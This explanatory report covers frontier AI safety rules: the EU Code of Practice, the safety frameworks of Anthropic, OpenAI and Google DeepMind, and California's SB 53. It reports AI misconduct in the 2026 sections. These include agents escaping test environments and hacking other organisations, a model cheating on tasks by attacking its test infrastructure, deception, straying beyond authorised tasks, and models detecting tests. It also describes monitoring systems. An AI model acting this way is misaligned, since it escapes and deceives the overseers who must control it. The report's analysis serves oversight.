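A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities despite the computing power used, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

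Computing power is easy to estimate before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 floating-point operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider capabilities more directly. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because more efficient training could produce the same abilities with less computing power. The Commission would then have to notice such a model and designate it.

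### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Only one of its three chapters deals with systemic risk. That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, draws on safety frameworks that AI companies had already written for themselves.

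The Code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the Act in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Code therefore offers weaker protection than a harmonised standard, which gives providers of high-risk systems a presumption of conformity.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reported in May that the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and that Meta is the most prominent company that refused. Meta had objected in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but it is still bound by the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show compliance with the transparency and copyright rules in some other way. In its guidelines, the Commission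 promises signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail.

### From the framework to the evaluations

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess systemic risks and keep them acceptable. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The signatory reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on it.

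The next step is to identify the risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

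The signatory must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, damage to the environment and concentration of power. Discrimination caused by an advanced model across many products might be a systemic risk, but a single bank's biased loan model would not be. The risk that a model behaves well only when it detects a test falls under loss of control, which covers deception.

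For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. For example, a criminal group with no specialists might use the model to find flaws in hospital software and then demand a ransom. Risk modelling breaks such a scenario into steps, and evaluations test how much the model helps with them. The signatory then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may give these estimates in words such as "moderate", which makes it hard to compare one company's estimates with another's.

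The Code requires testers to try to bring out the model's full abilities, using at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it. They must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and take steps to stop the model from hiding what it can do. The Code suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods, whereas the NIST framework sets no minimum effort for a test.

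Independent outside evaluators must normally take part as well. A signatory can proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also proceed without them if the new model is no more capable or dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model released before the Code can serve as a reference model without passing through the Code's full assessment, provided the signatory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

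### Who decides what is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria. For all four specified risks, the criteria must include risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined by what a model can do. A signatory may add other metrics, such as how often the model tries to deceive people. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The framework must describe the safeguards that each tier requires and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The signatory must also explain why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

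Reaching a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests how often its model can break into simulated company networks without human help. The first tier starts at 20% and requires the developer to monitor users for signs of hacking. The second starts at 50% and allows only vetted security professionals to use the model's hacking abilities. The model breaks into 21 of 50 networks, or 42%, which appears to put it in the first tier.

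The developer must then add a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and the safeguards may fail. Suppose outside testers have previously got scores 6 points higher than the developer's own, and new tools are likely to add another 5 points. The adjusted score is 53%, so the developer needs the stricter safeguards before release. With a margin of only 5 points, the score would have been 47% and monitoring would have been enough.

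The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size. Even an 11-point margin may be too small in this example, because with only 50 networks, chance could plausibly shift the result by 14 points in either direction.

If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must reduce it before proceeding. This could mean cancelling the release, restricting access or withdrawing a model already on the market. The developer adds safeguards and then repeats the assessment from the beginning. The developer still decides whether to proceed. It must say whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on that decision, but the Code does not require it to give them any.

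### Safeguards and the model report

The Code separates safety mitigations, which limit what a model does or helps people do, from security mitigations, which protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. Safety mitigations include removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse some requests, filtering its output and giving vetted users access first. These mitigations must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

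The company must specify which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. At a minimum, these include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, and insiders, who may be employees or AI models. The company must therefore reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's control, for instance by running it in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download, since stealing it would give an attacker little.

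Before release, the signatory writes a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report includes all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random selection makes it harder to show only the model's best behaviour. The signatory must give the AI Office the report by the day of release, though the Office may accept a shorter version at first and the full one up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the signatory normally updates the report at least every six months. It publishes a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

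After release, the company must keep gathering evidence about the model's abilities and effects. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards.

### Responsibility and incident reports

Commitment 8 deals with who manages systemic risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, identifies four responsibilities that providers must assign and describe in their frameworks. The Code gives an example of how to assign them:

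| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to incidents | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit |

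In this arrangement, the chief risk officer must not also run research or product development. Otherwise, the person checking a model's risks might also be under pressure to release it. The October analysis focuses on this division of duties because it is the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. It compares the arrangement with good practice in other safety-critical industries and offers companies a checklist. Companies must also give the people assigned these duties enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

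Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Most of the deadlines match those for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks by a model and cases where a model copies itself out of the company's control. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

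### Development and internal use before release

The Code's commitments cover a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release and use by the company's own staff. A signatory may therefore continue to develop a model, or use it internally, only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Before release, it must run lighter evaluations at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing power or when more employees get access. The security and incident-reporting commitments also apply before release.

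The full assessment and the model report usually come later, because the Code ties them to the model's release. A company could use a powerful model for months to write code for its successor before the AI Office received a report on the original model. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop or evaluate other models. If the company never releases the model, the AI Office may never receive a report on it.

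The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not a voluntary code. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts test environments beyond the AI Office's reach. If they are right, a signatory could break its promise about pre-release safety without breaking the law. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that a company's failure to assess risk during internal research could still count as a breach.

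### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Christoph, it can first demand documents and information, then evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and finally order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. If a company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. For large companies, the maximum fine is again 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

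The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Many of the questions were about copyright and training data, but providers of systemic-risk models got additional ones. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked what access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor use after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

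In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

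On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that at the end of July the EU announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies, though the two counts may overlap. The Code's lead drafters had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. Hiring is difficult partly because few Europeans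 have the necessary expertise, and many of those who do move to the US for higher pay or prefer other European cities to Brussels, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Office can also draw on the 60-member Scientific Panel and has set up a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

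### Whether the AI Office can make up for self-written criteria

The main criticism of these rules is that companies decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable and then report whether they have stayed within that limit. The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Competition also gives each company a reason to set high risk tiers and small safety margins.

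Defenders of the rules can reply that the AI Office sees the criteria and can challenge them. Under the NIST framework, the invented hospital could quietly raise its limit, whereas an AI company that changed a tier would have to record the change, explain it and send the new version to the Office within five business days. The Office also receives frameworks from all signatories. If four companies treat a given hacking ability as a reason to restrict access and a fifth does not, the Office can ask the fifth why, since the Code requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art".

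However, the Office does not have to approve a model before release, and it may get the full report three weeks afterwards. It also has no official limit to compare a company's tier with. It would have to argue that a 50% threshold was not "appropriate", much as an auditor has to argue that a hospital's test was not "consistent". Checking the evidence behind a report takes far more work than reading it. Suppose 15 companies each release two models a year, and the Office repeats the evaluations for the four specified risks, using three people for 20 working days each time:

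15 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 7,200 working days

A unit of 40 people has about 8,800 working days a year, so this would take roughly four-fifths of its time. The Office could realistically repeat a few evaluations, chosen without warning, and the possibility of a check might make companies more careful about the rest.

That deterrent is still mostly theoretical. By early December 2026 the Commission had asked questions but had not announced any evaluations, orders or fines under these rules. Four months is a short time, and Christoph notes that the EU's early cases under its law on online platforms produced no fines in their first year either. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic give the Office its first chance to reject a company's own judgement of what is acceptable, unless the research exemption puts the matter outside its authority.

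## The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The EU's Code of Practice took much of its procedure from policies that AI companies had already written for themselves. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies published the first versions voluntarily between September 2023 and May 2024, but laws in the EU and parts of the US now require similar documents. Each framework deals with a few extreme dangers and leaves most everyday harms to other company policies.

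Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind updated its framework to version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three texts. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

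### From a severe risk to a release decision

All three companies choose a few severe risks, set capability thresholds for them, test each model against the thresholds, add safeguards and then decide whether to proceed. OpenAI's framework describes these steps most clearly. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it could cause severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. There must also be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm and a way to measure the AI's ability to cause it. The harm must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

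OpenAI decided that three risks meet these conditions, and it set two thresholds for each:

| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
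| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

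OpenAI first runs automated tests, using scores set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It can then order a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by experts or a laboratory study. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may find better techniques later.

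A capability threshold specifies what a model can do, not how much risk is acceptable. How often a model that can break into a hospital's computers will actually do so depends partly on the company's safeguards, so the company must also estimate how well they work. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, while Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument" that the model is safe enough. Neither standard is a numerical limit like the invented hospital's five patients a year.

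METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared AI companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found accountability provisions in 12 companies' policies, but conditions for halting development in only eight, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The count does not measure how strict the conditions are.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold

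OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold in 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing.

Astra then got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical.

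OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, 85 of every 1,000 attempts would still succeed. If a separate filter caught 95% of those, about four would remain, but a trick that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

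To check what GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra would do on their own, OpenAI gave them very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring if OpenAI ran many tests. A model that cheats 2% of the time would have about a 13% chance of getting through 100 tests without cheating (0.98 to the power of 100).

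OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews this kind of evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed its training by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before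 paused any development over safety concerns. The two-week pause was also a response to an incident in which another OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Whether this partial pause complied with the framework depends on when Astra reached the threshold. OpenAI can argue that it made the finding only on 1 September, and that it had described the necessary safeguards by then. A stricter interpretation could be that Astra reached the threshold earlier, because it had the abilities before OpenAI finished measuring them. OpenAI had also stated in the framework that it expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so.

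### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. The fourth, automated research and development, covers AI that can do the work of top research teams. Anthropic currently assesses this threshold only for AI research.

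A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. For instance, suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one:

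9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement in a year

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is met only if progress actually speeds up. In a hypothetical example, a chip shortage would have cut the yearly improvement from ninefold to threefold, but AI systems doing research keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, since a ninefold improvement equals two successive threefold ones. Anthropic does not count this as meeting the threshold, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. The company would still depend on AI for half its progress, so the risk of sabotage by those systems could be substantial. Anthropic addresses that risk under its sabotage threshold.

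Anthropic's own conclusions changed within a few weeks. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the evidence on models from July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what followed. In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in an official filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

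Crossing this threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work, alignment assessments and published Risk Reports. It recommends much more for the industry, including protection against theft by the best-resourced states and misuse by a company's own chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting those recommendations unless its competitors do too.

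Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision if it relies heavily on the marginal risk argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger.

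OpenAI and Anthropic set different limits for the same danger. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, while one version of OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up from 2024. A company could pass Anthropic's threshold and remain well short of the fivefold speed-up, but it would still need to check OpenAI's other criterion, an AI research scientist better than any human.

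### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could use to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier.

Google DeepMind first runs early-warning evaluations, which are meant to show when a model is approaching a critical level. It then identifies the possible risks, analyses what the model can do and explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* puts the assessment of "inherent risk", the risk before safeguards, ahead of the step for reducing risk. This is close to the order in ISO 31000, though Google DeepMind judges for itself what is acceptable.

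Since April 2026 the framework has also had Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. Because a model just below the critical threshold still needs an assessment and safeguards, there is less reason to argue over whether it has crossed that threshold than there would be if it were the only one.

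The same update raised Google DeepMind's security standard for misuse risks by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in May 2025, when it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard it then applied to its strongest models. It argued that a terrorist was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to steal a copy, and that few employees were capable of stealing one.

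### Research as evidence, and the harms left out

AI safety researchers originally developed capability evaluations and alignment tests to learn how models behave. Under these frameworks, executives now use the results to decide whether to release a model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues claim by claim that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. One claim is that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities. Another is that severe misalignment in all situations would probably have been noticed. Part of the evidence for this second claim comes from experiments in which researchers designed training processes to produce bad behaviour. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of the claims.

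OpenAI now wants this kind of evidence before training as well as before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerge unpredictably and make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also places alignment testing and close monitoring at the point when its own staff start using a model.

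OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this estimate as the most concrete part of the August announcement. The system's detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false.

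These frameworks would not help the invented hospital much. If 1,000 hospitals each left 16 critical patients a year ranked too low, and a quarter of those patients suffered serious harm, the 4,000 people harmed each year would be enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the risk would not meet OpenAI's other conditions, because nurses ranked patients too low long before AI existed and hospitals can correct the problem once they notice it.

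A biased loan model would not qualify either. Anthropic handles non-catastrophic concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal effects. OpenAI refers to separate work on preventing bias in its products, and addresses political manipulation through its rules for model behaviour and product use. These measures may be effective, but a bad result on a bias test does not trigger the capability thresholds or the formal release process described above.

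To comply with EU and Californian law, OpenAI covers some of the omitted risks in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, so OpenAI can treat manipulation as a systemic risk for legal purposes even though it no longer tracks persuasion under the Preparedness Framework.

### Commitments that became weaker

Anthropic made the biggest retreat. Under earlier versions of its policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that promise with plans Anthropic expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry.

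Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This is a serious argument if competitors would continue and would be more dangerous. However, any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same reasoning, so all of them could continue even though each would prefer a general pause. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

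Anthropic's policy now requires a delay in only two situations, both involving a model that crosses the automated research threshold. The company must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model but can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. In the more likely case, where some competitors are close behind and at least one is careless, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic, which says it would still strongly consider pausing.

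In return, outsiders get more information. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models are as dangerous. It must share the full version with at least 200 employees. Outsiders can check whether a report appeared on time, but they would find it much harder to show that a company should have judged its own argument too weak. Under the old policy, a missing safeguard could have been a clear breach.

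Anthropic had already loosened some testing rules in October 2024, extending the maximum interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six and dropping a fixed safety buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had missed the old interval by three days and had not designed one set of tests to establish the buffer. It said that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable buffer. These explanations are reasonable, but the company did change rules it had found difficult to follow.

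OpenAI made its main changes in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards. Some of this difference comes from a change in measurement. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It now measures the model's full ability and evaluates the safeguards separately. A model now rated "high" could therefore, with strong safeguards, be no more dangerous in use than one rated "medium" under the old system.

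OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but do not rule one out, because standards can still fall a long way if each company stays only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

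### Three decisions in 2026

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cybersecurity, so the company's managers chose the restriction without the policy requiring it. OpenAI's framework would probably have required the company to add safeguards before releasing a model with similar abilities.

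OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of Astra that it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal, which Reuters cited, described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

The Preparedness Framework supported this decision but did not require it. A model with Critical hacking ability needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions, and evidence of deception weakens the case that those safeguards are sufficient. But the framework sets no maximum rate of deception, and good alignment is only one of several ways to make that case, so OpenAI could have tried to rely on closer monitoring instead. Its managers judged that the model was not good enough by standards the company had tightened in August.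 The first Astra had done well on alignment tests, so the decision also shows why each version needs its own.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

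Anthropic's written policy probably did not require Amodei to delay the training run. The company had told investors three weeks earlier that it had met the automated research threshold, but a mandatory delay also requires clear evidence about competitors, and OpenAI was close behind or level. Anthropic also had no finished policy on the speed of development, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it had announced in October that it would write one. Another chief executive could therefore have followed the written policy and started training in November.

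### Outside evaluators inside the companies

At all three companies, the people who stand to gain from releasing a model also judge whether it is safe enough. Anthropic partly accepts this criticism, writing in its policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate. Until such a system exists, the company offers outside reviews, reports to the board and the trust, and channels for employees to report violations anonymously.

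Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve their selection. Anthropic calls the process an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

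OpenAI's 2025 framework made a weaker commitment to outside review. OpenAI promised outside tests of dangerous abilities when it thought them necessary and they were "available and feasible", and its Safety Advisory Group could seek independent opinions if it wished. In August 2026 the company said it intended to involve external organisations as it revised the framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced closer access for outside evaluators in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work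 with it in a similar way. They evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models within an agreed scope. OpenAI's rules for the arrangement cover conflicts of interest, disputes and conversations with employees. The evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

This access makes it harder for a company to present only its best evidence. In its November review of Anthropic, METR used extensive private data and reached a less reassuring conclusion about the July models, which readers of the public report could not have checked. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected METR's findings.

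Unlike bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, METR can publish its disagreement but cannot stop a release. The companies also choose which evaluators to admit and can end a voluntary arrangement, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access may be reluctant to criticise them harshly, even if it takes no money from them.

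## United States law on frontier models

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. California and New York have turned AI companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties for the largest developers. Since June 2026, the federal government has also used a voluntary testing arrangement and its powers over exports to influence when companies release their strongest models.

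### Which developers and harms SB 53 covers

The first of the state laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models whose training uses more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the rule of thumb used for the EU threshold, a model that learns from 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach it:

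6 × (1.11 × 10^12) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 10^26

Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards a model's total training compute. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its first training run would exceed the 10^26 threshold after another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning.

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined under that clause.

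SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
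- evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

These numbers are lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, but they still exclude most of the harms that other frameworks cover. If the invented hospital's triage assistant seriously harmed 4,000 patients a year across 1,000 hospitals, none of them would count under SB 53, because each case is a separate incident and the assistant did none of the listed things. The biased loan model and the man who poisons his brother also fall outside the definition. A billion-dollar cyberattack in which criminals directed the model at every step would probably be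 excluded too, since people would be overseeing the model.

### A duty to follow one's own framework

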